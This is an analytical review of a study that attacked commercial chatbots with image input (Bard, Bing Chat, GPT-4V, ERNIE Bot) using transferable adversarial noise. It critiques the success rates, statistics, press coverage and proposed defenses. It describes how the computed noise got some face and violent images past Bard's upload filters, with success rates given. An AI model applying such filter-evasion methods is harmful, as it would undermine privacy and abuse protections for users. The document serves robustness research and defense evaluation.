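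Dong and colleagues wrote that describing pictures wrongly is "not very harmful in some sense". They worried more that similar images could make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Others had already done this to open models, using full access to the weights, but Dong and colleagues left the same attack on closed commercial models for future work. The 22% and the other rates in the table don't directly measure how often that attack would succeed.

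The researchers also considered adversarial training as a defense, which had produced the hardened classifiers in the earlier tests. They called it arguably the most effective method known, but doubted that it suits very large models. It can make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, and it often takes at least ten times as long as normal training, which is already very expensive for models of this size. A model hardened against one kind of change may also remain vulnerable to another. For example, training on images in which each pixel value changes slightly may not protect against changes that are small overall but large in a few values.

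The researchers preferred to clean the picture before the model receives it, since a company can add a cleaning step to an existing product without retraining anything. One of their two suggestions was diffusion purification, in which an image generator adds noise to the uploaded picture and then removes the noise, ideally along with the attacker's changes. They considered this approach promising but had not shown that it worked on Bard.

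SSA-CWA succeeded 97.5% of the time against a classifier with exactly this defense, which is a reason for caution. The test favored the attack, because the classifier was a ResNet-50 and the surrogates included networks of the same design. A company with a secret encoder would be better protected. Even so, it seems odd to recommend the defense without mentioning this result.

### How the press reported it

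News coverage made the study sound more like a security breach than a test of image description. The South China Morning Post reported on it in early November 2023, the week after governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. The headline was about how criminals could exploit ChatGPT, but further down, the article said that the paper didn't explain how anyone would exploit the weaknesses.

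The article also gave the success rates for Bard, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot but left out the 45% for GPT-4V, the only figure that directly concerned OpenAI's model. It dated the paper to October, when the paper already included that result. It also linked the three rates to 200 altered images, the number the researchers released with their code, but the rates come from 100 images.

Gizmochina's *Chinese researchers uncover security flaws in AI models including ChatGPT* (2023) changed more details. The South China Morning Post had reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended the summit and called for stronger technical controls on AI risks. Gizmochina said Wu had addressed "these alarming findings" there. Nothing in the earlier report supports that. The newspaper had also quoted an anonymous researcher's complaint that researchers work much more on attacks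 than on defenses, which Gizmochina attributed to the study. Gizmochina, too, omitted the figure for GPT-4V.

The technology news site The Decoder included GPT-4V and repeated the ranking with Bard at the top. It added that GPT-4V often gave at least a vague description instead of blocking the request. The sentence attack was meant to produce a wrong description in reply to a harmless request, but The Decoder described it as a way to make chatbots answer requests they should have rejected. It also reported success rates of "up to" 22% and 86%, as if these were the highest of several results for each chatbot, when each was the overall rate for the main attack.

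*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) contains a milder version of the same confusion. It correctly gives the 22% as a rate for image descriptions, but presents the study as evidence that closed models are vulnerable despite robust text filters. Dong and colleagues tested image filters, and the 22% measures how often Bard misidentified what was in a photograph.

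## What a success rate counts and how much a hundred images show

A chatbot can fail on an altered picture in several ways, and researchers disagree about which ones count as a successful attack. The success rates of 22% against Bard and 45% against GPT-4V therefore depend partly on the scoring rule. They also come from only 100 pictures, enough to show that ERNIE Bot did much worse than the other three systems but too few to tell whether Bard did better than Bing Chat.

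### Five answers to one panda

Suppose a researcher alters a photograph of a panda, uploads it and asks for a description. The chatbot might confidently name the wrong object, give a description too vague to be right or wrong, claim to see no picture, refuse to answer, or report that the picture is noisy. Three published tests used the same attack method, SSA-CWA, but would score these answers differently.

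Dong and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the model misidentified the main object in the image. They ignored other errors and listed refusals separately. In the smaller companion test on Bard, Chen and colleagues sorted the failures into misdescription, blindness and refusal. They illustrated these categories with screenshots but did not define them.

The third test is part of *MultiTrust* (2024), a large benchmark of chatbots with image input. Several researchers from the Bard study also worked on it. *MultiTrust* counts an answer as correct if it mentions the right object, as judged by GPT-4, and defines the attack success rate as the drop in the share of correct answers.

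The answers in this table are invented.

| Answer to the altered panda | Bard study | Companion test | *MultiTrust* formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman with dark hair is looking at the camera." | Success | Misdescription | Success |
| "There are soft dark and pale shapes, perhaps something from nature." | Probably success | Unclear | Success |
| "I can't see a picture. Could you upload it?" | Unclear | Blindness | Success |
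| "I can't help with this picture." | Rejection | Refusal | Success |
| "The picture is too grainy for me to tell what it shows." | Probably rejection | Unclear | Success |

All five answers count as successes under the formula in the last column because none mentions a panda, but only the first certainly counts as one under the Bard study's rule.

Vague answers are hard to classify. Taken literally, the Bard study's rule doesn't count them as successful attacks, since a chatbot that names nothing hasn't named the wrong thing. But Dong and colleagues explain the high success rate against GPT-4V by saying that it gave vague descriptions where Bing Chat declined to answer. That explanation makes sense only if they counted at least some vague descriptions as successes. In one of their published examples, GPT-4V took a snail for "a face or figure", which is wrong but not very definite. In another,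 it took a group of antelopes for hands, which is a clear error.

Noise reports are also hard to count. According to Dong and colleagues, Bing Chat rejected 30 images because it found noise in them, so each of those answers was both a refusal and a noise report. They list no rejections for GPT-4V, so if it ever reported noise, the graders must have counted that answer among the 45 errors or the 55 other answers.

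GPT-4V probably did report quality problems sometimes. In *MultiTrust*, it named the right object in 31% of the altered pictures and reported noise or poor quality in 29%. The average for such reports across all 21 models was 3.2%, so GPT-4V made them far more often than most. One of the pictures showed a panda. GPT-4V called it an "abstract or heavily processed photo", described two glowing orbs in the middle, and suggested that the background might be tree bark or rock. That answer is vague, reports a quality problem and makes wrong guesses, so it would fit three of the five rows.

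According to the benchmark's text, an attack has failed if the model describes the picture as noisy or of poor quality, but the scoring formula makes no exception for such answers. For GPT-4V, the share of pictures that produced a wrong or vague answer without any warning is 40% if none of the noise reports also named the right object, and 69% if all of them did.

The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that uses a chatbot to sort uploaded photographs would regard all five answers as failures. A blind user would much rather hear that a picture is too grainy than hear about a woman who isn't there. The claim in the Bard study is that the images mislead chatbots, and the strict rule seems right for measuring that, as long as the graders leave vague answers out.

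Results under the strict rule also depend on how precisely the chatbot has to name the main object. The labels for these photographs come from ImageNet, which distinguishes many breeds of dog. The *MultiTrust* researchers replaced such labels by hand with simpler ones, such as "dog". Dong and colleagues don't say whether the wrong breed counted as the wrong object. It probably didn't, because otherwise the chatbots would have made more errors on the original photographs than the 0% to 4% reported.

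Errors in details don't count toward the success rate, so it is lower than it might be. In the benchmark, the open model InternVL-Chat described an altered photograph of a butterfly as a painting with two other figures in the background. Much of the answer was invented, but it counted as correct because it named the butterfly.

An attack's success rate also depends on the question the model is asked. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the open model LLaVA gave completely wrong general descriptions of two altered pictures but still answered most questions about other details correctly. On a set of science questions with pictures, its accuracy fell only from 71.6% to between 64.8% and 69.8%, depending on the attack. Those attacks targeted the label of the central object, though. The main attack in the Bard study pushes the whole embedding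 away from the original, so it may do more damage to the details.

Dong and colleagues tried other wordings of the prompt on Bard, such as "Summarize the visual content of the image." They report that pictures that succeeded with the first prompt also succeeded with these. But they give no success rate for the other wordings, and all the ones they list ask for a description.

### How Bard failed in the companion test

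Of the three tests, only the companion test separates blindness from other failures. The table shows its results for the spectrum simulation attack (SSA) alone and for the combined attack. Each row covers 100 images, and the last column is the sum of the three before it.

| Attack | Budget | Misdescription | Blindness | Refusal | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 16/255 | 4% | 16% | 2% | 22% |
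| SSA-CWA | 16/255 | 12% | 27% | 4% | 43% |
| SSA | 32/255 | 20% | 36% | 1% | 57% |
| SSA-CWA | 32/255 | 28% | 38% | 4% | 70% |

Blindness was the most common failure in every row. At the smaller budget, SSA-CWA succeeded 12% of the time if success means misleading Bard, or 43% if it means stopping Bard from describing the picture.

Chen and colleagues give no results for the original pictures in this test, so Bard's ordinary unreliability may explain some of the blindness. It can't explain all of it, because blindness rose from 16% to 38% as the attacks got stronger. They also describe the rejection rate of SSA-CWA as substantially higher than that of SSA. If they mean the refusals, the evidence is very thin, with 4 against 2 at one budget and 4 against 1 at the other. Even if both attacks were equally likely to cause a refusal, five refusals would split 4 to 1 or more unevenly about 37%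 of the time.

The later study's 22% is best compared with the 12% in the second row, although that study ran its attack for 50 times as many rounds and had no category for blindness in its results.

In the table, blank and wrong answers rose together each time the attack got stronger, which is some reason to doubt that the longer attack simply turned blank answers into wrong ones. If the later study instead left blank answers uncounted, and they were as common as before, Bard failed to describe 54 of the 100 pictures correctly: 22 wrong, 5 declined and 27 blank.

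### What to do with declined pictures

A chatbot that declines more pictures has fewer chances to get one wrong. Bing Chat declined 30 of the 100 altered pictures but only 1 of the originals, so the alterations caused nearly all of its refusals. Of the 70 it answered, it got 26 wrong (37%). Bard answered 95 and got 22 wrong (23%). Counting only the answered pictures widens the gap between their error rates from 4 percentage points to 14.

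Bing Chat's 37% error rate covers only the pictures it answered. It declined 30 others in which it found noise, and these may well have been the ones it was most likely to misread. If it had answered everything, its error rate would have been between 26%, with all 30 described correctly, and 56%, with all 30 wrong. The results don't narrow this range. For Bard, the same calculation gives 22% to 27%.

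Adding the declined pictures to the wrong ones shows how often a user got no correct description. By this measure, Bing Chat did worse than GPT-4V, at 56% against 45%, although its share of wrong answers was much lower. Bard's figure is 27%, or 54% if the blank answers occurred but weren't counted. Bard therefore did either much better than Bing Chat or about the same, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

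### How precise a hundred pictures are

Dong and colleagues drew their 100 pictures at random from the set of 1,000, and a different draw would have given somewhat different rates. Researchers usually express this variation as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The true rate is the one for the same attack, the same version of the chatbot and the kind of picture the researchers sampled, so the interval doesn't apply to receipts, road signs or medical scans.

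For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead of the simpler textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, textbook intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The textbook method also fails when a count is zero. Bard misidentified none of the 100 original pictures, and the textbook interval for that result runs from 0% to 0%, as if an error were impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

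If p is the observed rate, n the number of pictures and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For Bard, p is 0.22 and n is 100. The middle of the interval is 0.230 and each end is 0.080 away, which gives a range of 15% to 31%. The middle is slightly above 22% because the formula shifts every result a little towards one half, by less as n grows.

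| System | Wrong, of all 100 pictures | Wrong, of pictures answered |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% (15% to 31%) | 23% (16% to 33%) |
| Bing Chat | 26% (18% to 35%) | 37% (27% to 49%) |
| GPT-4V | 45% (36% to 55%) | 45% (36% to 55%) |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% (78% to 91%) | 86% (78% to 91%) |

On either measure, the bottom of ERNIE Bot's interval is more than 20 points above the top of any other chatbot's. Luck in the choice of pictures could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

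The intervals for Bard and Bing Chat overlap over most of their length. Two rates can still differ when their intervals overlap, so it's better to calculate an interval for the difference. Assuming the two tests are independent, that interval runs from 8 points lower for Bing Chat than for Bard to 16 points higher. A Bayesian calculation of the sort Bowyer and colleagues recommend, starting with no opinion about either rate, gives a probability of about 74% that Bing Chat's rate is higher, which is hardly enough to support a ranking.

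The evidence that Bing Chat is more vulnerable is stronger when only answered pictures are counted. The interval for the difference runs from about zero to 28 points, which is at the edge of conventional statistical significance. But the two chatbots answered different sets of pictures, and Bing Chat's set excludes the 30 it rejected as noisy. A difference between the sets could have produced the gap or hidden a larger one.

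Dong and colleagues gave no margin of error when they ranked Bard as the most robust system. Bard has the lowest observed rate of wrong answers on both measures in the table. Its lead over GPT-4V is large enough to take seriously, but its lead over Bing Chat is too small.

If the two chatbots made their errors independently, researchers would need about 1,800 pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22% and 26%, but the whole set contains only 1,000.

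The same calculation for the comparison with the companion test gives an interval of roughly zero to 20 points for the increase from 12% with 10 rounds to 22% with 500. The extra rounds may therefore have nearly doubled the success rate or had almost no effect.

The trial with different combinations of surrogates is even weaker evidence, because it used only 20 pictures. Four successes out of 20, the result with all three encoders, give an interval from 8% to 42%. One success out of 20, the best result with a single encoder, gives an interval from 1% to 24%. These intervals overlap, so the true rates behind the observed 20% and 5% could be the same, for example 15%.

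### Comparing chatbots on the same pictures

Those intervals don't take into account that all four chatbots received the same 100 altered pictures. Some pictures are harder than others for any chatbot, and the noise may have worked better on some of them, but these differences largely cancel out when two systems are compared on the same pictures. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about language models that answer the same questions. Using the same items makes the comparison more precise as long as the two systems tend to fail on the same ones, which is usually the case.

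McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two chatbots' yes-or-no results on the same pictures. It uses only the pictures that misled one chatbot but not the other. If neither chatbot is more easily misled, these pictures should split about evenly between the two. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in text from language models, uses Wilson intervals for individual rates and McNemar tests for comparisons on the same tasks.

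Dong and colleagues published only totals for the Bard study. The test would need a table with one row per picture and one column per chatbot, showing whether each answer was correct, wrong, vague, blank or a refusal. Chatbots answer partly at random, so several answers to each picture would be better than one.

Even with the full table, though, a paired test on these 100 pictures couldn't have separated Bard from Bing Chat on wrong answers. Bard was misled by 22 pictures and Bing Chat by 26. If every picture that misled Bard also misled Bing Chat, then 4 pictures misled Bing Chat alone and none misled Bard alone. A split of 4 to 0 in either direction happens by chance 12.5% of the time, well above the usual limit of 5%. If no picture misled both, the split is 26 to 22, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about two times in three.

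In larger tests, though, pairing could greatly reduce the number of pictures needed. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take 1,800 pictures if the errors were independent, but probably only about 200 if they overlapped completely.

GPT-4V gave 45 wrong answers and Bing Chat gave 26. Even if they got none of the same pictures wrong, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time, and any shared errors would make the evidence of a difference stronger. Comparing GPT-4V with Bard under the same assumption gives a figure below 1%. GPT-4V therefore did give more wrong answers than either of them on these pictures, at least as the researchers graded them. It is less certain that GPT-4V was easier to mislead than Bing Chat, because Bing Chat avoided many possible errors by declining to answer.

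The overlap would matter most in the companion test, where Chen and colleagues got 12 wrong descriptions with SSA-CWA and 4 with SSA at the smaller budget. Presumably they used the same 100 pictures for both. If SSA-CWA misled Bard on the same 4 pictures plus 8 others, the attacks differed on 8 pictures, all in favor of SSA-CWA, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the two attacks worked on entirely different pictures, they differed on 16, with 12 favoring SSA-CWA and 4 favoring SSA, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 8% of the time. The claim that the common weakness attack helped on Bard is fairly convincing in the first case and doubtful in the second.

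### What the design leaves open

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the choice of pictures, not for faults in how the researchers ran and graded the test.

People apparently graded the answers by hand. Dong and colleagues don't say how many graders there were, whether two of them ever scored the same answer, or whether they knew which pictures were altered. A grader who expects the attack to work may be quicker to call a doubtful answer wrong. But some errors take little judgement to spot, such as two published ones in which Bard mistook four people for an ostrich and two men for a stone castle. The graders probably weren't marking many ordinary descriptions wrong either, since the error rates on the original pictures were only 0% to 4%.

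That check is less helpful for vague answers, because clear photographs seldom produce them. This problem could affect GPT-4V's 45% the most. If a stricter grader had not counted 10 vague answers as successes, the rate would have been 35%, with an interval from 26% to 45%, and the gap between GPT-4V and Bing Chat would no longer be clear. Almost any grader would reach similar figures for ERNIE Bot, whose published errors include describing a beetle as a town with a lawn and a cup of coffee as a watch.

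The lack of a random-noise control is a more serious omission. The researchers could have moved every pixel value up or down by 16 steps at random, uploaded those pictures and counted the errors. The noise would have been as strong as the budget allows but would have had no computed pattern. The original pictures can't replace this control because they have no added noise.

The weak results with single encoders suggest that grain alone didn't confuse Bard. So does the companion test, in which SSA misled Bard much less often than SSA-CWA within the same budget. That comparison isn't perfect, because the budget limits only the largest change to a pixel value, and one attack may use more of it than another. Still, it seems very likely that the computed pattern caused most of Bard's errors.

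Nobody published similar comparisons for the other three chatbots. Bing Chat declined pictures because it found noise, so random noise might have led it to decline as many, and might also have made GPT-4V's descriptions vague. ERNIE Bot made the most errors on clean pictures, 4 in 100, so it may also have been the most sensitive to noise. The 86% success rate against it is hard to attribute to random noise alone, but without a control one can't say how much the noise contributed.

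The products may also have shrunk or compressed the uploaded images, but this hardly weakens the claim that the chatbots are vulnerable. An attack that accounted for those steps might have worked better.

Compression may not have made much difference. On image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that SSA-CWA succeeded 100% of the time even when the defender compressed the picture as a JPEG, resized it at random or reduced the number of colour levels. With a budget of 4/255, the rates fell to between 88% and 96%. As in the test of diffusion purification, the surrogates included networks of the same design as the target, which favoured the attacker.

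Preprocessing is a bigger problem for comparisons between products. If Bard shrank its uploads heavily and GPT-4V didn't, Bard would have made fewer errors for a reason unrelated to how well its model resists adversarial images. A user may not care which part of a product protects them, but a researcher can't tell from these results which model is more robust.

The tests on Bard and GPT-4V were also about a month apart, and Dong and colleagues don't give exact dates for Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot. Companies can change a chatbot without announcing it, so the four rates don't show how the chatbots compared on a single day. But a month is a short time, and the researchers used the same altered pictures in every test instead of improving them for the later ones.

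If anything, the choice of attack made success against Bard more likely, because the researchers had compared combinations of surrogate models on Bard before choosing a set of three. Bard still had the lowest rate of wrong answers, so this choice can't explain why the other systems did worse.

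## Face filters, toxicity filters and refusals as defenses

Of the safeguards in the tests, only Bing Chat's refusals responded to the alterations themselves. Bard's filters screened for faces and violent or sexual content, so an altered photograph of an ostrich contained nothing for them to detect. GPT-4V's vague answers may not have been a safeguard.

| Behaviour | Likely purpose | Likely place | Trigger |
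|---|---|---|---|
| Bard rejects pictures of people | Privacy | Filter on the upload | A face |
| Bard rejects violent or sexual pictures | Preventing abuse | Filter on the upload | Harmful content |
| Bing Chat declines noisy pictures | Unclear | The model, or what Microsoft built around it | Noise |
| GPT-4V answers vaguely | Probably none | The model | A picture it reads poorly |

### What the filters looked for

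Dong and colleagues found two image filters while testing Bard. If a picture showed a face, Bard replied, "Sorry, I can't help with images of people yet." If it showed something violent, bloody or pornographic, Bard replied, "I can't process this file." They suggest that Google added the filters to protect privacy and prevent abuse. The word "yet" sounds more like a limit on a new feature than a defense against attackers.

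Two fixed replies with different wording suggest that two separate checks ran before the language model, but a model trained to refuse could have produced the same replies.

The other companies' published safeguards also dealt with content. Microsoft blurs faces but leaves the rest of the scene for the chatbot to describe, and OpenAI's scan for harmful text would find none in a photograph of a panda covered in adversarial noise.

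Bard rejected a few altered pictures in the main test, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its filters. The noise apparently made a filter detect a face or something harmful in a picture that contained neither. These false detections may have kept wrong descriptions from the user.

### Evading the face filter

A face detector marks regions of a picture and scores how likely each is to contain a face. Dong and colleagues used three open detectors as surrogates and again used SSA-CWA to compute noise that lowered these scores on all three. They then uploaded the pictures to Bard and counted a success whenever Bard described a picture instead of rejecting it.

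The test used 100 pictures from each of two collections, FFHQ and LFW. FFHQ has 70,000 pictures of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and LFW has 13,233 pictures of celebrities at 250 by 250 pixels.

| Collection | Evaded at 16/255 | Evaded at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 4% | 7% |
| LFW | 8% | 38% |

The researchers write that their methods "easily" evade both of Bard's defenses. That is hard to reconcile with the face results in the first column, where the filter stopped 96 of the 100 FFHQ pictures and 92 of the 100 LFW pictures at the budget used in the rest of the study.

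The few successes may not all be due to the attack, because Dong and colleagues don't report how many of the unaltered pictures Bard rejected. If Bard normally missed 4 faces in 100, the attack on the FFHQ pictures at 16/255 had no effect.

However, faces the detector would have missed anyway can't explain most of the 38%. Only 8% of the LFW pictures got through at the smaller budget, so if the researchers used the same 100 pictures both times, at least 30 of the 38 points must come from the stronger alterations. Random noise of that strength might also have hidden some of the faces.

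The word "easily" is partly justified if the attacker is persistent. If attempts were independent, a 4% success rate per attempt would give an even chance of at least one success in 17 attempts. They probably aren't independent, because a large, sharp, well-lit face is likely to be hard to hide every time.

The larger budget also matters more here than in the test of descriptions. Someone trying to get their own upload past a filter doesn't need to hide the noise. The picture only has to stay clear enough for Bard to describe, so 32/255 is a reasonable choice, and an attacker could go higher.

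An attacker who doesn't mind visible changes could try something much cruder than computed noise, such as cropping the photograph or painting a bar over the eyes. Dong and colleagues didn't compare their attack with such edits, so it's unclear whether an attacker would need it. Nearly invisible noise is more useful when somebody else uploads the picture, for example after saving it from a website.

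In one published example of a successful attack, Bard described a promotional poster for a 2006 album by the singer Lee Hyori, giving her name and describing her hair. If the filter was there to stop Bard from identifying people, this answer defeated its purpose. But it doesn't show that Bard recognised her face, because the poster may have had her name on it, or Google Lens may have matched it with a web page.

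### Does resolution explain the difference?

Dong and colleagues observe that the attack seems to work better on lower-resolution pictures, but they compared only two collections. At 16/255, the attack succeeded 8 times on the LFW pictures and 4 times on the others. If the collections were equally easy to attack, chance would split 12 successes at least that unevenly about 39% of the time. At 32/255, the counts were 38 and 7, a difference far too large for chance. The LFW pictures were clearly easier to attack, but resolution may not be the reason.

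Based on the number of pixel values alone, one would expect the opposite. An FFHQ picture has 3,145,728 values and an LFW picture has 187,500, so an attacker can change about 17 times as many in the FFHQ picture.

Higher resolution could still help the defender if Bard shrank uploads before looking for faces. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 250 merges about 17 pixels into one. Where the attacker raised the values of some of those pixels and lowered others, the changes partly cancel out. An LFW picture is already 250 pixels a side, so it would keep almost all of its noise.

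LFW contains celebrities, and its pictures probably also differ from those in FFHQ in sharpness, lighting, compression and how much of the frame the face fills. If a detector detects a small or blurry face with only low confidence, a slight change to the image is enough to make it miss the face.

The researchers could have tested their explanation by shrinking the FFHQ pictures to 250 by 250 pixels and attacking them again. If the success rate at 32/255 had risen from 7% to near 38%, resolution would have been the likely cause. If it had stayed near 7%, something else about the pictures would have to be the cause.

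### Evading the toxicity filter

To test Bard's toxicity filter, Dong and colleagues collected 100 violent, bloody or pornographic pictures by hand. Some open detectors of such content run a simple classifier on CLIP embeddings, so the researchers reused their main attack on embeddings, hoping that Bard's filter relied on similar features. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, 36% of the pictures got past the filter.

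The word "easily" seems fair here, because more than a third of the pictures got past the filter with no more noise than in the main test, even though the attacker knew nothing about it.

The toxicity filter may have been easier to evade than the face filter because violence is a matter of degree. In one published example, Bard rejected the original photograph of uniformed soldiers standing in a line with guns. Newspapers print similar photographs every day, so a small change to such an image may be enough to get it past a filter. Fewer images are likely to be borderline for a face filter, since a face is either present or not.

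For the same reason, the lack of a test on unaltered pictures matters more here. People disagree about what counts as too violent, and Bard might have accepted some of the 100 originals. The researchers may have kept only pictures that Bard had rejected, which would solve the problem, but they don't say so.

An attacker also needs Bard to describe the picture correctly once it is past the filter. Evading the filter is no use if Bard then mistakes a violent picture for a bowl of fruit. The attack makes a correct description harder because it disturbs the features that Bard needs to recognise the content.

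Dong and colleagues recognise the problem, but reply that the attack misleads Bard's descriptions fairly rarely, so some pictures, such as the one of the soldiers, evade the filter and are still described correctly.

They don't count these cases. If Bard misread 22% of the pictures that got through, the same rate as in the main test, it would have described about 28 of the 36 correctly. The real number may be lower, because the pictures whose embeddings moved far enough to evade the filter are probably also the ones Bard was most likely to misread.

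### Bing Chat's refusals and GPT-4V's vague answers

GPT-4V got 45 of the altered pictures wrong and declined none, while Bing Chat got 26 wrong and declined 30. Bing Chat also used GPT-4, so the two may have read pictures with the same model. However, Microsoft's announcement doesn't establish that its version matched the one the researchers tested in October.

Suppose that GPT-4V misread 45 pictures and described the other 55 correctly, and that Bing Chat would have misread the same 45 if it had answered every time. Bing Chat gave only 26 wrong answers, so the other 19 errors must be among the 30 pictures it declined. GPT-4V would have described the remaining 11 correctly. Bing Chat's refusals would then have prevented 19 of 45 errors and withheld 11 of 55 correct descriptions.

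By this measure, declining noisy pictures was a useful but clumsy defense. If Bing Chat had declined 30 pictures at random, it would have avoided 13 or 14 errors. The defense had little effect on ordinary photographs, as Bing Chat declined only 1 of the 100 originals.

So the whole gap in wrong answers could come from what Microsoft built around a shared model. It could also come from two different versions of GPT-4, and distinguishing these explanations would require results for each picture. If Bing Chat misread many pictures that GPT-4V described correctly, the two probably weren't running the same model on the same input.

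It's also unclear which part of Bing Chat detected the noise. Microsoft may have added a separate detector, but the model could have done it alone, since GPT-4V's answers often mentioned noise in a 2024 test. If so, an instruction from Microsoft to decline unclear images would have been enough to make the model refuse.

A vague answer is a weaker form of caution than a refusal, and how much it helps the user depends on the wording. Users can see that they shouldn't rely on "something blurry, perhaps an animal", but GPT-4V called a snail "a face or figure", which sounds like a description.

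An attacker can respond to a policy of refusing noisy pictures by using less noise, but this also weakens the attack. Nobody tested the same pictures on Bing Chat with less noise, so it isn't known how effective an attack could have been while still avoiding refusal.

### Cleaning the picture first

Dong and colleagues preferred purification as a defense. In the diffusion version, an image generator adds noise to the picture and then cleans it. The noise has to be strong enough to drown out the attacker's changes but weak enough to leave the subject of the picture recognisable. This gets harder the more the attacker is allowed to change the image.

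Chen and colleagues test this defense in several ways in the companion paper. The table gives the success rates of SSA-CWA against a ResNet-50 classifier protected by diffusion purification.

| Surrogates | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary ResNets, two hardened models | 16/255 | 97.5% |
| Four ordinary ResNets | 16/255 | 95.0% |
| Three Inception-type networks, ResNet-152 | 16/255 | 94.6% |
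| Four ordinary ResNets, two hardened models | 4/255 | 33.2% |

The first two ensembles included a ResNet-50, the same design as the target. The third didn't, although it included the larger ResNet-152 from the same family, and the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Similarity between surrogate and target therefore can't have contributed much to the high success rates.

Purification did far better at 4/255. Part of the remaining 33.2% may not be due to the attack, because the least successful method in the same test scored 22.0%, and the purified classifier may make some of those errors without any attack. The defense seems to work against small changes but do almost nothing against the larger ones used on Bard.

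SSA-CWA misled the unprotected Bard only 22% of the time, so the classifier results don't mean that it would have misled Bard 97.5% of the time with purification. But they give little reason to expect that purification would have lowered the 22% by much.

Another purifier, NRP, worked much better against SSA-CWA than against plain repeated gradient steps, one of the simplest attacks in the comparison. With the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, SSA-CWA succeeded against NRP 36.0% of the time, and the simple attack succeeded 90.4% of the time. Against diffusion purification the order was reversed, with 95.0% for SSA-CWA and 68.6% for the simple attack. An attacker can choose the method after learning which purifier a company uses, or try both.

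A kind of cleaning that takes less computation is to add random noise to the upload without removing it afterwards. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tried this on the open chatbot LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Their strongest attack reduced the chatbot's scores almost to zero, but adding noise raised them to about the level of chatbots with specially hardened encoders and hardly worsened descriptions of ordinary pictures.

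The researchers attribute this to the unstable embedding of an adversarial image. Random noise barely moves an ordinary picture's embedding, but it moves an adversarial image's embedding a long way, mostly back towards that of the original picture. As the researchers added more noise, the similarity between the embeddings of the attacked and original pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

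The defense worked even when the attacker prepared for it by averaging over many noisy copies of the picture. It failed against an attacker who knew everything about the system, including the defense, but people who attack a commercial chatbot from outside don't have that knowledge.

It may still not stop the images from the Bard study. SSA-CWA adds random noise to its working copies at every step, so its images have already been selected to survive noise. Chen and colleagues tested SSA-CWA at 16/255 on a classifier that uses random noise as its defense, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The two results point in different directions, but they don't directly contradict each other because this test was on a classifier, not a chatbot.

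Warning the model in its prompt helped much less. Malik and colleagues told the chatbot that the picture might be altered, or that it certainly was, and the ordinary version improved only marginally under a strong attack. Such a warning might make a chatbot decline more pictures, as Bing Chat did, but it doesn't correct the encoder's errors.

### Training the encoder on adversarial images

Dong and colleagues objected to adversarial training for very large models because it takes a lot of computing, lowers accuracy and protects against only a narrow range of attacks. But results from their collaborators, Chen et al., were more encouraging for adversarial training than for purification. With only ordinary ResNets as surrogates, their SSA-CWA attack succeeded 95.0% of the time against diffusion purification but only 22.6% of the time against the most resistant adversarially trained classifier.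 Success rates against adversarially trained classifiers were much higher when the surrogates also included adversarially trained models.

Later work has partly answered the objection about cost, because a developer can get much of the benefit by hardening only the vision encoder. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) took two encoders that other researchers had already trained on adversarial images, using web collections with billions of pictures, and built LLaVA around each one with the usual training. Somebody still has to pay for the adversarial training, but only once and only for the encoder. The larger encoder has about 1 billion parameters, while the language model has 7 billion.

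They also tested these chatbots with SSA-CWA, following the *MultiTrust* benchmark's procedure, on 100 attack images computed on six encoders at 16/255. The new chatbots were 10 to 12% more accurate than the next best, which used versions of CLIP that other researchers had hardened less.

A lead of that size on 100 pictures is encouraging but not decisive. The surrogates also seem to have been ordinary encoders, which favours the defender. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that images made on one of their two hardened encoders transferred well to the other, but few transferred between these two and the CLIP group. The hardened encoders are public, so an attacker could add one to the ensemble.

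This protection made the chatbots' answers about ordinary pictures worse. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the larger hardened encoder lowered the CIDEr score from 126.5 to 110.4. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with captions written by people. The loss was greatest on questions about text in pictures, where accuracy fell from 44.1% to 24.3%. For a blind person who wants a label read aloud, that loss would outweigh the protection.

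By 2026 the loss in performance from this defense had shrunk considerably. In their later paper, Malik and colleagues used encoders trained on adversarial images with captions, with no final round of training on labelled ImageNet photographs. The table shows average caption scores and the percentage of questions answered correctly. In the attacked columns, the attacker had full access to the chatbot and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

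| Version of LLaVA | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Lightly hardened CLIP (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| New hardened encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| New hardened encoder, chatbot also hardened | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The new encoder in the table is about the same size as ordinary CLIP. A larger one did better, averaging 100.0 on ordinary captions and 44.2 under attack, so the loss in ordinary caption quality had practically disappeared. Even the best versions still lost more than half of their caption score under attack, but that attacker had the chatbot's weights, which nobody outside Google had for Bard.

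The order in which developers harden the parts of a chatbot matters. When Malik and colleagues trained the chatbot on adversarial images but kept the ordinary CLIP encoder, its score on ordinary captions fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still failed almost completely under the strongest attack. They conclude that training the rest of the chatbot can't compensate for an encoder whose output is so easily disturbed.

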